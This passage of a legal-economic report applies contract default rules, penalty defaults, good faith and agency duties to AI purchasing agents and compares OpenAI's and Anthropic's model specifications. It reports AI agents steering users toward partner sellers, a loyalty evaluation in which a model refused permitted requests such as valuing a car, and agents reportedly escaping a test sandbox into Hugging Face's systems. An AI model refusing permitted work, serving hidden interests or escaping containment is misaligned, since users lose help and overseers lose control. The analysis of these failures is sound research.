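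Their readers also had help that an agent won't get. Somebody had already found the gap, marked its place in the document, described the event that made it matter and written out four possible answers, one of them right. A purchasing agent has to notice for itself that the warranty is missing. In the catering negotiations run by Sajja and colleagues, the models rarely raised contingencies unless the researchers prompted them to, which gives some reason to doubt that an agent would notice. The 61% for reconstructing a provision in the models' own words may be a better guide to how an agent would perform than the 87% for choosing from a list, although the two figures come from different sets of contracts and different scoring methods.

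Inferring what the parties wanted also does nothing to protect people outside the deal. If the bystander asked the manager whether the agent should buy the $1.40 chairs, the manager might well reply "Oh, of course!" That answer would accurately reflect the principal's wishes, but the seller would bear the loss.

Because models are weak at inferring unusual terms, people who want something unusual may need to say so. A charity may want used chairs to avoid waste, and be happy to go without a warranty. If it orders 200 chairs without saying this, a model that relies on convention will look for new ones, and a different model may well do the same because the models' errors overlap. The charity's past orders might correct the mistake if the agent can see them. Otherwise the charity should use its few words to ask for used chairs and leave its ordinary wishes unstated, since a model is likely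 to guess those.

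## Default rules that apply when nobody has said otherwise

When the document, past dealings and custom don't settle a missing term, often because the parties never shared an intention about it, a court can use a term implied by law. Most of these terms are default rules, which apply unless the parties choose another, but some are mandatory and apply whatever the parties have written.

An AI agent also needs a way to decide what to do when its instructions don't cover a situation. Whatever it does then is in effect its default, even if nobody chose it.

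### Default and mandatory terms in a sale

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer and a seller can conclude a sale without fixing a price, and the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time of delivery. If they name no delivery date, the seller must deliver within a reasonable time. A merchant who deals in goods of that kind also gives an implied warranty of merchantability, which mainly means that the goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If an office chair collapses under a person of ordinary weight, the merchant has broken this warranty even though nobody mentioned quality.

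The parties can replace any of these terms, but they cannot disclaim the duty of good faith. They can agree on how to measure it if their standard is not manifestly unreasonable. A term can be a default for some buyers and mandatory for others. In Britain, a business cannot exclude its duty to supply goods of satisfactory quality when it sells to a consumer, but it can when it sells to another business, if the exclusion is reasonable.

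The law also needs rules on how to opt out of a default, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls altering rules. Parties can displace the reasonable price by naming their own. Excluding the warranty of merchantability in writing is harder, because the disclaimer must use the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous. A seller can also use a phrase such as "as is", which buyers commonly understand, or rely on a course of dealing or a trade usage. Strict formalities protect a buyer who might otherwise miss the change, but they make opting out harder for everyone.

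### The majoritarian theory

Charles Goetz and Robert Scott gave the standard economic account of defaults in two articles in the 1980s. They argued that because bargaining takes time and money, the law should supply the terms most parties would have chosen if bargaining were free. Most parties can then leave those terms out of their contracts, and only people with unusual wishes have to pay for drafting. Scholars call such terms majoritarian defaults.

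The implied warranty fits this account. A chair manufacturer can usually find and prevent defects more cheaply than its customers can, so most buyers and sellers would put the risk of a defective chair on the seller and adjust the price. Goetz and Scott also warned that parties who want something different can find such a default hard to escape, because courts tend to read an express term as an addition to the implied terms rather than a replacement for them.

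Under the majoritarian theory, the default is the term that most people want. This approach works well if a wrong default harms each person about equally, and if people outside the majority know they have to speak up.

### Penalty defaults and the broken mill shaft

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the best default is sometimes one that a party dislikes, because it gives that party a reason to speak up and reveal information. They called this a penalty default.

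One of their examples is a puzzle in the Code. A court will supply a missing price but will not enforce a sale beyond the quantity shown in writing, so if the document names no quantity, the default is zero, even though nobody signs a contract to buy nothing. Ayres and Gertner explained the difference by who can supply the missing term more easily. A court can find the market price of an office chair, but it would struggle to work out how many chairs a company wanted, and the company could easily have written the number down.

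Penalty defaults can also counter strategic silence, a cause of incompleteness for which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the same 1989 article. The standard illustration is the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). The crankshaft of a steam mill in Gloucester broke, and the mill's owners hired a carrier to take it to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, the mill stood idle, and the owners sued for lost profits.

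The court held that a party who breaks a contract owes only the losses that arise naturally from the breach, or that both parties could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract. Many millers would have had a spare shaft. A carrier who didn't know that this mill had none was therefore not liable for the profits. (According to the published summary of the facts, someone had told the carrier's clerk that the mill had stopped, but the judges reasoned as though nobody had.)

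Some invented figures show how the rule changes behaviour. A delay costs an ordinary miller £10 and the owner of a stopped mill £300. One customer in twenty owns a stopped mill. Delays happen 10% of the time, but the carrier can cut that to 2% by sending a special cart for £5. Competition keeps the carrier's charges down to its costs.

If the carrier is liable for all losses by default and no owner discloses his circumstances, it expects to pay an average of £2.45 per shipment and adds that to every bill. An owner who reveals that his mill has stopped will get the special cart and be charged £11, which is £5 for the cart plus an expected loss of 2% of £300. He is better off saying nothing and paying £2.45. The carrier then takes no special care, so the expected loss on his shipment is £30, although the special cart would have cut the total expected cost to £11.

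Under the *Hadley* rule, an owner who says nothing pays £1 for protection against an ordinary £10 loss and bears the other £290 himself, which costs him £29 on average.

| The owner of the stopped mill | Expected cost if the carrier owes all losses | Expected cost under *Hadley* |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | £2.45 | £30 |
| Tells the carrier | £11 | £11 |

The *Hadley* rule gives a miller with unusually high losses a reason to speak, so the carrier learns which shipment needs the cart. The carrier could also have learned this under full liability if the ordinary millers had asked for a discount, but then nineteen customers in twenty would have had to speak instead of one. Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell made a similar comparison in 1991.

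### Objections to penalty defaults

In 2006 Eric Posner reviewed the usual examples and concluded that contract law contains no penalty defaults. *Hadley* can be read as a majoritarian rule, since most senders have ordinary losses and would like cheap carriage. Ayres replied in the same journal that penalty defaults do exist and should. For anyone designing a new default, the label matters less than whether the rule leads the party with the information to disclose it.

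The default rule may fail to get the mill owner to speak up, as Jason Scott Johnston pointed out in 1990. If the carrier has no competitors, it can charge a customer who reveals that his mill has stopped almost anything up to £30. The owner then gains almost nothing by speaking, and may keep quiet under either rule.

A penalty default also works only on people who know about it. An owner who has never heard of *Hadley* loses his profits, and the carrier still learns nothing about his mill. This seems to be the most serious objection to using penalty defaults with ordinary users of AI agents, because the penalty would fall mainly on people who didn't know they were supposed to say anything.

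Even people who know the default may favor it because it is the default. In experiments Russell Korobkin reported in 1998, law students playing a company's lawyer tended to prefer a damages term when told it was the default. So when most people keep a default, that is weak evidence that they would have chosen it.

### When the majority's wish is the wrong default

The best default minimizes the total expected loss, counting both the harm to people who end up with a term they did not want and the burden on others of opting out.

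To write this as a formula, let *p* be a group's share of all users, *L* the loss to a member of that group if the default applies, *k* the cost of opting out and *a* the share of users who know what the default is. Users who know the default opt out if that costs less than living with it. The average cost of a default is then the sum, over all groups, of

p × [a × min(k, L) + (1 − a) × L]

Suppose an agent tidying a user's files finds duplicates. If it keeps them, 90% of users lose $5 in storage and clutter, and the rest lose nothing. If it deletes them, those 90% lose nothing, but the other 10% lose $1,000 because they needed some of the copies, perhaps as a backup or as evidence of an earlier draft. Users would vote nine to one for deletion. But if nobody opts out of the default, keeping the files costs an average of $4.50 per user (90% of $5), while deleting them costs $100 (10% of $1,000).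 Deletion would be the better default only if fewer than about one user in 200 needed the copies.

This result can reverse if users can opt out. If opting out costs $1 and everyone knows the default, the default should be what the majority wants, because it is cheaper for 10% of users to opt out than for 90%.

| Share of users who know the default | Average cost of keeping | Average cost of deleting |
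|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.50 | $100.00 |
| 90% | $1.26 | $10.09 |
| 100% | $0.90 | $0.10 |

The two defaults lead to equal total losses when about 99.2% of users know what the agent will do. Below that level, the few users caught by surprise lose more in total than everyone else saves. The majoritarian theory therefore depends heavily on users knowing what the agent will do whenever a minority has far more at stake.

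Designers could avoid choosing a single default by giving each user a different one. Ayres and Gertner distinguished tailored defaults, such as a reasonable price, which a court works out for each deal, from untailored ones that are the same for everyone. An agent that remembers its users could tailor its defaults very finely, but this would be worthwhile only if it recognised more than 95.5% of the users who need their duplicates. If it recognised 95% of them and deleted everyone else's files, the losses of the 5% it missed would average $5 across all users, whereas keeping everyone's files costs $4.50 per user. In Arbel and Hoffman's masking experiment, models predicted only 60% of the hidden clauses that reversed a convention, which gives little reason for confidence, although recognising an unusual user is a different task.

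Designers rarely know the losses the formula requires, and those that matter most may be too rare to show up in testing. The formula also includes only users' losses. For the chair listed at $1.40 by mistake, a designer would have to add the seller's loss, or buying would come out as the better choice.

### Defaults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications

AI developers already write default rules in specifications, which are documents that set out how their models should behave. The best-known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Besides the AI developer and the user, both documents recognise a business that builds a product on the model, such as the provider of the purchasing agent. OpenAI calls this business a developer and Anthropic calls it an operator, so this report uses "deploying business" for both.

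In the October 2025 version of its Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives every rule one of five levels of authority. The level determines who can change the rule and how.

| Level | Who can change the rule | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI | A revision of the Spec |
| System | Only OpenAI | A revision, or a system message |
| Developer | The deploying business | An explicit instruction |
| User | The user or the deploying business | An explicit instruction |
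| Guideline | The user or the deploying business | An explicit instruction, or a cue from context |

Root rules resemble mandatory terms in a contract. Most prohibit actions such as helping to cause a catastrophe, and if two of them conflict, the model should do nothing. The other levels contain defaults and instructions given during use. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the design as a small set of rules that nobody using the model can override and a larger set of defaults. For instance, if a user asks the model to roast him, it should generally comply despite a lower-level policy against abuse.

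User-level defaults and guidelines have different altering rules, meaning that they differ in what it takes to displace them. Users can displace a guideline without mentioning it. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The model may also infer such a change from background knowledge or the user's history. A user-level default stays in force until somebody expressly changes it, much as the warranty of merchantability generally applies unless the seller disclaims it in the right words. OpenAI prefers to make as many rules as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic.

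In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged. According to the company's summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that deploy the model direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

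In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a principle that agents acting in the world should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. The calculation supports the same cautious default. The principle used to be a root rule, but Mowshowitz reports that the new version makes it a user-level default. He regrets the move, though it may change little in practice because users could already authorise such actions. By the reasoning above, a user-level default is sensible. Users who want their duplicate files permanently deleted can say so, but an agent should not infer their permission from a cluttered folder.

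The new Spec also has a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The reason may again be that the losses are unequal, since mistaking a real system for a simulation could do serious damage, while being careful in a simulation wastes only a little effort. The careful default can therefore be right even if most tasks that look like tests are tests.

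Anthropic relies less on listed defaults and more on the model's judgement. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company reserves fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few high-stakes behaviours. It grants that rules make a model's conduct more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) therefore spends most of its length on the considerations Claude should weigh, in the hope that Claude could work out for itself any rule the company might have written. Within Anthropic's limits, businesses that deploy Claude can adjust and restrict what it does, and users can make further adjustments as far as the business allows.

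In contract terms, Anthropic's approach is closer to "a reasonable price" than to a fixed tariff. This suits unusual cases but makes it harder for users to predict what the model will do. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI defended specific defaults by arguing that a model could in theory derive many answers from general principles, but that doing so on the fly was impractical and made its behaviour less predictable. The 2026 revision moves some way towards Anthropic's position by dropping most of the detailed style rules, although Mowshowitz still sees a contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

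### What the specifications provide for unstated wishes

Both companies expect their models to look beyond the literal instruction. The 2025 Spec gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the 2026 version, states the broader aim that models should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a user wants. Anthropic tells Claude to attend to a user's unstated standards and to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally.

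The 2026 Spec also limits this kind of inference. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants can undermine that person's ability to choose. The model may point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it should not treat a decision it predicts as one "the user has already made".

Lawyers sometimes confuse two justifications for filling a gap, the parties' agreement and the law's authority to supply a default. When a court supplies a majoritarian term, meaning one that most parties would want, it often describes the term as what these parties would have agreed to. They did not actually agree to it, and it binds them because the law provides it and they left it in place. Likewise, an agent that buys chairs without a warranty because most companies would accept them is applying a default, and the manager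 has not approved that choice.

### Whether silence amounts to consent

Leaving a default in place amounts to consent only if the person knew what the default was and had a practical way to change it. People often know little about the defaults that apply to them. In most American states, the default lets an employer fire a worker for any reason that no statute forbids. When Pauline Kim surveyed workers in Missouri in the 1990s, 89% wrongly believed that the law would prevent an employer from firing someone out of personal dislike. Workers who believed this and didn't ask for job security when they were hired had not decided to go without it.

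Publishing the terms doesn't solve the problem. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and reported in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. People are probably even less likely to read a specification, which is longer than most licences and further from the point of sale.

There seems to be no equivalent survey of people who use AI agents, but several facts suggest that they would do no better:

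- OpenAI's release notes list four revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and the reorganisation followed in October. A user who had studied one version would soon have been out of date.
- A deploying business can override a user-level default, and the 2025 Spec acknowledges that users may not know about the business's instructions. A company's purchasing agent could therefore be less careful about irreversible actions than the Spec suggests, without the manager ever seeing the message that made it so.
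- Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.
- Models do not always follow their specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's Spec discouraged. As Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes, OpenAI still acknowledges that its models in use do not fully reflect the Spec, and users can find out how well they do only by using them.

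Researchers could easily test this directly by giving users a set of tasks, asking them to predict what their agent will do about duplicates, warranties or cancelled orders, and comparing the predictions with what it does. The results would give the value of *a* in the formula. Deleting duplicates would require a score above 99%, and nothing in the evidence from employment or software contracts suggests that users would come close. Where a mistake costs only a dollar or two, even a low score would be acceptable, and the default could follow what most users want.

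The same ignorance weakens penalty defaults aimed at users, because a harsh default would mostly punish people who had never heard of it. It would work better against the company that provides the agent, because that company has lawyers and knows its own arrangements. If the rebate in the chair order belonged to the customer unless the provider's contract clearly stated otherwise, the provider would have to disclose the arrangement or give up the rebate.

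### The chairs without a warranty

The seller who offers suitable chairs at $120 without a warranty may simply not include a manufacturer's guarantee. In that case, American law still gives the company the implied warranty of merchantability, assuming the seller is a merchant in office furniture. But if the listing says the chairs are sold "as is", the agent probably gives up that protection on the company's behalf by clicking "buy".

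The distinction can decide which chair the agent should buy. Suppose the same chair with a two-year guarantee costs $135, which adds $3,000 to the order. Replacing a chair costs $150 including labour. The guarantee covers ordinary wear, which will break eight of the 200 chairs at a cost of $1,200. It also covers a defect in the whole batch, which has an 8% chance of happening and would cost $30,000, for an expected cost of $2,400.

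| How the $120 chairs are sold | Expected cost of failures to the company | Price of the guarantee | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied warranty intact | $1,200 | $3,000 | Chairs at $120 |
| "As is" | $3,600 | $3,000 | Chairs at $135 |

If the implied warranty applies, the seller is liable for a defective batch and the guarantee isn't worth its price. (The figures ignore the cost of pursuing the seller, which would make the guarantee more worthwhile.) If the seller has excluded the warranty, the guarantee is worth buying. An agent with a fixed rule such as "prefer the cheapest chair" or "always get a warranty" would be wrong in one of the two cases. A better default would be to accept chairs without a guarantee but not chairs sold "as is", unless the manager has agreed to them or the saving is large.

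The words "as is" are also evidence about the chairs' quality. The seller knows more about the chairs than the buyer does, and a seller with doubtful stock has a reason to disclaim the implied warranty openly. An agent that sees the phrase should consider a bad batch more likely, unless every seller in the market uses it.

But automated purchasing weakens this protection. The Code requires a written disclaimer of merchantability to be conspicuous so that a human buyer will notice it. An agent reads small print as easily as capital letters, but the manager who bears the loss never sees the disclaimer. In 2003 the Code's sponsors proposed a different test for records meant for electronic agents. A term would count as conspicuous if a reasonably configured agent could take it into account without human review. The sponsors withdrew the amendments in 2011 after the states had failed to adopt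 them. Under such a rule, a seller could satisfy the law by making the disclaimer readable to the agent, and the company would depend on the agent to refuse the chairs or tell the manager that the warranty was missing.

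## Good faith, loyalty and the limits of an agent's authority

Default rules supply particular terms, such as a price or a warranty. They help less when a party keeps to every term of a contract and still defeats its purpose, because nobody can list all the ways of doing that in advance. Contract law handles this problem with a general duty of good faith. When one person acts on behalf of another, the law of agency adds stronger duties and also gives the agent authority to do things the principal never mentioned.

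### What good faith protects

In American law, section 205 of the second Restatement of Contracts imposes on each party a duty of good faith and fair dealing in performing and enforcing the contract. Section 1-304 of the Uniform Commercial Code does the same for transactions under the Code, which generally defines good faith as honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Neither duty governs negotiations before there is a contract. English law has no such general duty, although its courts sometimes imply one into a particular contract.

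Scholars disagree about what the duty protects. Suppose the company signs a contract for 200 chairs at $140 each and may reject any chair that is not "to its satisfaction". The market price then falls to $100, and the company rejects perfectly good chairs so that it can buy cheaper ones elsewhere. Most judges would call that bad faith, but they could give different reasons:

- The official comment to section 205 emphasizes faithfulness to an agreed common purpose. The clause was there to protect the company from poor chairs, and the company used it to escape the price.
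- Steven Burton argued in 1980 that a party acts in bad faith when it uses its discretion under a contract to recapture an opportunity it gave up by signing. The company gave up the chance of a lower price when it agreed to pay $140, and the rejection takes that chance back.
- Robert Summers argued in 1968 that good faith has no general meaning of its own. The phrase merely excludes the many kinds of conduct that courts have condemned as bad faith, such as slacking off, refusing to cooperate or inventing a pretext.

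These accounts can lead to different results. If the price has not moved and the manager honestly dislikes a fabric that nearly every other buyer would accept, Burton would find no bad faith, because the manager never gave up the chance to reject chairs he disliked. A court following Summers might still find bad faith because the rejection was capricious. Under the common-purpose account, the answer depends on whether the clause was meant to protect the manager's taste or only the quality of the chairs.

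For an AI agent, the common-purpose test seems the most usable of these. Burton's test depends on why a party acted, and a language model's stated reasons for a choice may not be what produced it. A list of condemned conduct grows only after somebody has misbehaved in a new way.

None of these accounts requires a party to put the other side first. In *Market Street Associates v. Frey* (1991), a tenant's lease let it ask its landlord, a pension trust, to finance improvements. If the negotiations failed, the tenant could buy the property at a formula price, which had fallen below market value. The tenant asked for financing without mentioning this clause. The trust, apparently having forgotten the clause, refused, and the tenant then claimed the right to buy. Judge Richard Posner thought a party may profit from knowing more about the market than the other side, but may not deliberately exploit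 the other side's oversight about its rights under the contract. The court sent the case back for a trial on what the tenant had intended, and the tenant lost.

### What agency law adds

In the law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is *fiduciary*, which means the agent must act for the principal's benefit within it.

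Under section 2.02 of the third Restatement of Agency, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct expressly or implicitly call for, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. This authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want when deciding how to act. Authority that the principal never put into words is called implied authority.

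In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight, for up to $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. An agent who has heard about recent problems with the mail can reasonably choose UPS, even though the principal didn't mention carriers. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the authority granted and may have to pay the extra $50.

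The third Restatement sets out duties that govern how the agent uses this authority. The table compares them with good faith, using the order for 200 office chairs as an example.

| Rule | What it requires | How it applies to the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Don't use the contract to defeat its purpose | A seller can keep quiet about a cheaper rival, but can't deliberately send chairs with missing parts |
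| Implied authority | Do what you reasonably understand the principal to want | The buyer can choose the colour, but can't cancel the company's other orders |
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit and take no secret profit | The buyer can't pocket a commission from the seller |
| Care | Use the competence and diligence normal for such work | The buyer checks that the seller can deliver by Friday |
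| Obedience | Stay within your authority and follow lawful instructions | The buyer doesn't pay $155, even for a much better chair |

Good faith assumes that each side pursues its own interests and limits how far it can go in doing so. It can require some effort, as when Cardozo inferred a promise of reasonable efforts in *Wood v. Lucy*, but it leaves the seller free to seek the highest price the company will pay. Implied authority is based on the principal's objectives and gives the agent a goal to work toward. An agent with no interests of its own would have little need for a limit on self-interest, but it would still have to decide whether the company wanted a warranty.

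### Implied authority and value alignment

Like a principal instructing a human agent, a programmer can't list every constraint on an AI agent. Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a law scholar, compare the AI agent's written objective to a principal's express instructions, and value alignment to implied authority. AI developers mostly pursue value alignment by training their models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

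Riedl and Desai expect such training to rule out most plans that would openly harm the user or anyone else. It is less reliable at preventing ordinary misjudgements. In early 2025 a journalist's shopping agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. "At the best available price" is a sensible term to imply into a request for groceries, but during a bird-flu outbreak the agent also has to judge whether its principal would rather pay a very high price or go without eggs.

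The parallel is useful but loose. A developer sets standards of helpfulness and harmlessness for everybody, whereas implied authority depends on what a particular principal has said and done. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask their models, in their specifications, to infer a user's unstated wishes, which is the nearest technical counterpart to implied authority. Agency law also treats honest mistakes more leniently. An agent who reasonably misreads the principal has still acted with authority, and the principal bears the consequences, but an alignment researcher would record the same misreading as a failure.

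Riedl and Desai think computer science has neglected loyalty. In one of their examples, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. The agent buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. In another, an agent passes over the cheapest phonograph because a different seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent acquired in training. Both agents are disloyal by the standards of agency law, but they look helpful and harmless because the user gets the product within budget and never learns that it was available for less.

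The way these systems rank instructions makes the problem worse. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the instructions of a business that deploys a model rank above the user's. In OpenAI's example, an assistant asked about a competitor's product offers to describe its own company's similar products. This is acceptable if the assistant plainly works for the shop. But an agent that a platform offers to shoppers as their own buyer would be disloyal if it followed an instruction to do the same.

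The other neglected subject is third parties. Computer science usually models an agent and the person who gives it an objective, but a purchase also involves a seller. If a human agent has authority to make a deal and reveals who the principal is, the contract is between the principal and the seller. An agent who conceals the principal can be held to the contract personally, and a seller who loses money because an agent lacked authority can sue the agent. Riedl and Desai want developers to treat disclosure as part of honesty so that, for example, a restaurant can tell a regular customer's agent from a bot that books tables to resell them.

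Although loyalty has been neglected, some work on AI does address it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a later article by Desai and Riedl (2026), cites a 2020 paper by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues that had already proposed loyalty as a goal for AI design. Under Anthropic's constitution, businesses can also restrict how Claude helps users but cannot turn it against users' interests. This rule is weaker than loyalty, because an agent that buys the $450 item has arguably served the user, only less well than it could have.

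### An attempt to test for loyalty

Loyalty is hard to measure because a disloyal choice can look like an ordinary one. In a project commissioned by the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026, *Loyal Agent Evals*) tried to turn loyalty into behaviour that a program can check. Greenwood's contract gives an AI agent duties to act, to be loyal and careful, to obey and to disclose. A second file limits the agent's authority, with a maximum of $200 per purchase, a list of approved vendors and a ban on subscriptions that renew automatically, among other limits.

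Greenwood put the duties and limits into the prompt of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave it 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. Seven automatic checks tested for particular behaviours, and a larger model judged each answer as a whole against a description of what a loyal agent should do. The results below are from April 2026 and leave out scenarios to which a check did not apply.

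| What was checked | Scenarios | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The user gets a chance to confirm or correct a purchase | 47 | 47 |
| Payments from vendors don't influence the advice | 3 | 3 |
| The agent respects a website's machine-readable terms | 4 | 4 |
| The law comes before company policy | 3 | 3 |
| Whole answer, consumer scenarios | 40 | 33 |
| Whole answer, business scenarios | 7 | 7 |

The perfect scores on specific duties are weaker evidence than they seem. Only three scenarios tested a conflict of interest. In one, the agent was supposed to recommend a television and disclose any affiliate relationships. It recommended three sets without an explicit disclosure but still passed the conflict check, and the judging model also passed it, with a score of 0.50 out of 1. The confirmation check also passes an agent that refuses the request, since there is no purchase to confirm. The model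 only wrote replies, with no shop to buy from and no commission to gain for anyone, so the test measured what it said it would do.

The seven failures are more informative. In all of them, according to Greenwood, the model refused to do something within its authority. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it could only carry out transactions with certain vendors. It refused to recommend a restaurant for much the same reason. The model treated the file's limits on what it could buy as limits on what it could talk about.

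In agency terms, the model misjudged its implied authority. A reasonable human assistant with a $200 spending limit would still feel free to look up the price of a car. One of the seven refusals is easier to defend. The user wanted a credit report on another person to give to a bank, and the model refused on privacy grounds. Greenwood counted this as a failure because the expected answer was to prepare the report carefully.

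Greenwood suspects that a prompt full of cautious duties makes a model more likely to refuse, and recommends adding an explicit duty to act, with examples of permitted work. Running the same model with and without the contract would show whether the duties cause the refusals. Today's agents run on far more capable models, so the failure rate of 17.5% on consumer requests is weak evidence about them. The trade-off between caution and usefulness probably remains, though, and an agent that does nothing would pass any test that checks only for disloyal or unauthorised acts.

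### Who would owe the duty

Making a model loyal does not settle who is answerable if an agent turns out to be disloyal. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, argues that the companies that develop and deploy agents should owe the duty of loyalty. Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. It has no legal personality, so nobody could enforce the duty against it, and it has no assets to pay a judgment. A federal appeals court reasoned along similar lines in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), the court held that when an AI agent enters a password-protected site, whoever told it to do so is responsible.

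The common law alone probably won't impose a duty of loyalty on AI companies. Agency requires the principal to control the agent, and an AI company's customers do not control the company. Contracts don't currently fill the gap either. In April 2026 Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found none that accepted such a duty. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses states that the company and its customer are not each other's agents.

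Greenwood proposes that businesses building agents on these models accept defined duties in their own contracts. Suppliers of legal software already do something similar, because law firms need them to act as confidential agents to protect lawyer-client communications. This could work where customers demand it, but a provider that earns money from hidden rebates has the least reason to accept such duties voluntarily.

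Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want legislation, which would impose four obligations on developers and deployers:

- disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions;
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more;
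- get consent before certain high-stakes actions, or actions in sensitive fields such as finance.

They don't think disclosure is enough without the other obligations, because a user can't see the options the agent passed over. The duty would cover only the task the user had delegated. It would start with regulated fields such as healthcare and finance, so it wouldn't at first apply to purchases such as office chairs.

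A broader proposal came from the US Senate. On 29 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), published a draft of the AI AGENT Act and asked for comments. The law would give approved consumer agents access to large online platforms and require them to act in their users' best interests. Under the draft's text, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), an agent may not act in a way that

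- benefits the agent to the user's detriment,
- results in reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, or
- is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

The agent must also show the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records of its actions that the user can see, and not delegate its authority to another agent without the user's express permission. These provisions roughly reproduce the duties of loyalty, obedience and care, and "reasonable expectations" partly serves the function of implied authority. The duties are mandatory terms, so no contract or consent can waive them, and a company can't use inconsistent terms of service to lower what a user may reasonably expect.

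The draft's rule against self-dealing has a gap. The draft defines the agent as software and the provider as the company behind it, but the rule mentions only benefits to the agent. Read literally, it doesn't cover a rebate paid to the provider. A court would probably read the rule more broadly or rely on the user's reasonable expectations, but naming the provider would make the text clearer.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" books a far more expensive room than the user expected.

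### One self-interested agent with one principal

Agency law was developed for human agents who have their own interests, can be held liable for betraying their principal, and normally answer to one principal at a time. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar whose work Desai and Riedl discuss, concludes that the usual legal and economic frameworks seem ill-suited to agents that operate so differently from humans.

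The purchasing agent shows how poor the fit can be. It gains nothing from a rebate, so a threat to take the money away would have to target its provider. It also receives instructions from the model's developer, the business that deploys the agent and the user, who may want different things. And it may be more than one agent, if it leaves the search to one system and the payment to another.

Copies of a popular model may represent both the buyer and the seller in a sale. A human agent can't act for both unless both consent. Two copies of a model needn't share confidential information, so the usual worry about leaks may not apply. But if the model tends to concede too early, or to favour whoever makes the first offer, both copies will do the same. Nobody has worked out whether the law should treat this as a conflict of interest.

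Desai and Riedl accept that software should not be equated with a human agent, but they propose treating agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and then asking which engineering methods meet it. Their main example is the API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The receiving program can reject requests, and it can require proof of identity and payment before accepting them. If the company gives its purchasing agent a payment account that rejects payments for any chair over $150, the agent cannot overspend through that account, and no threat of punishment is necessary. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain their actions early enough for the user to prevent mistakes as well as correct them.

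This is a good answer for spending limits, but it is weaker where the receiving program doesn't know the limits. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that an agent currently presents the credentials its user shared with it, so a shop or bank sees only the user and can't refuse requests the user didn't authorise. Technical barriers can also fail. In July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

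This kind of engineering does even less to ensure loyalty. A payment account with a $150 limit will approve the same chair at $130 or $135, whatever the agent's reason for choosing the more expensive one. Desai and Riedl recognise this and propose that developers also train their models to value loyalty.

### The rebate

Training the model may not be enough to deal with the rebate in the chair order, where a seller pays the agent's provider for each sale. If the provider removes cheaper sellers from the search results before the agent sees them, the company will overpay even if the agent loyally chooses the best remaining offer. This is a strong reason to place the duty on the provider.

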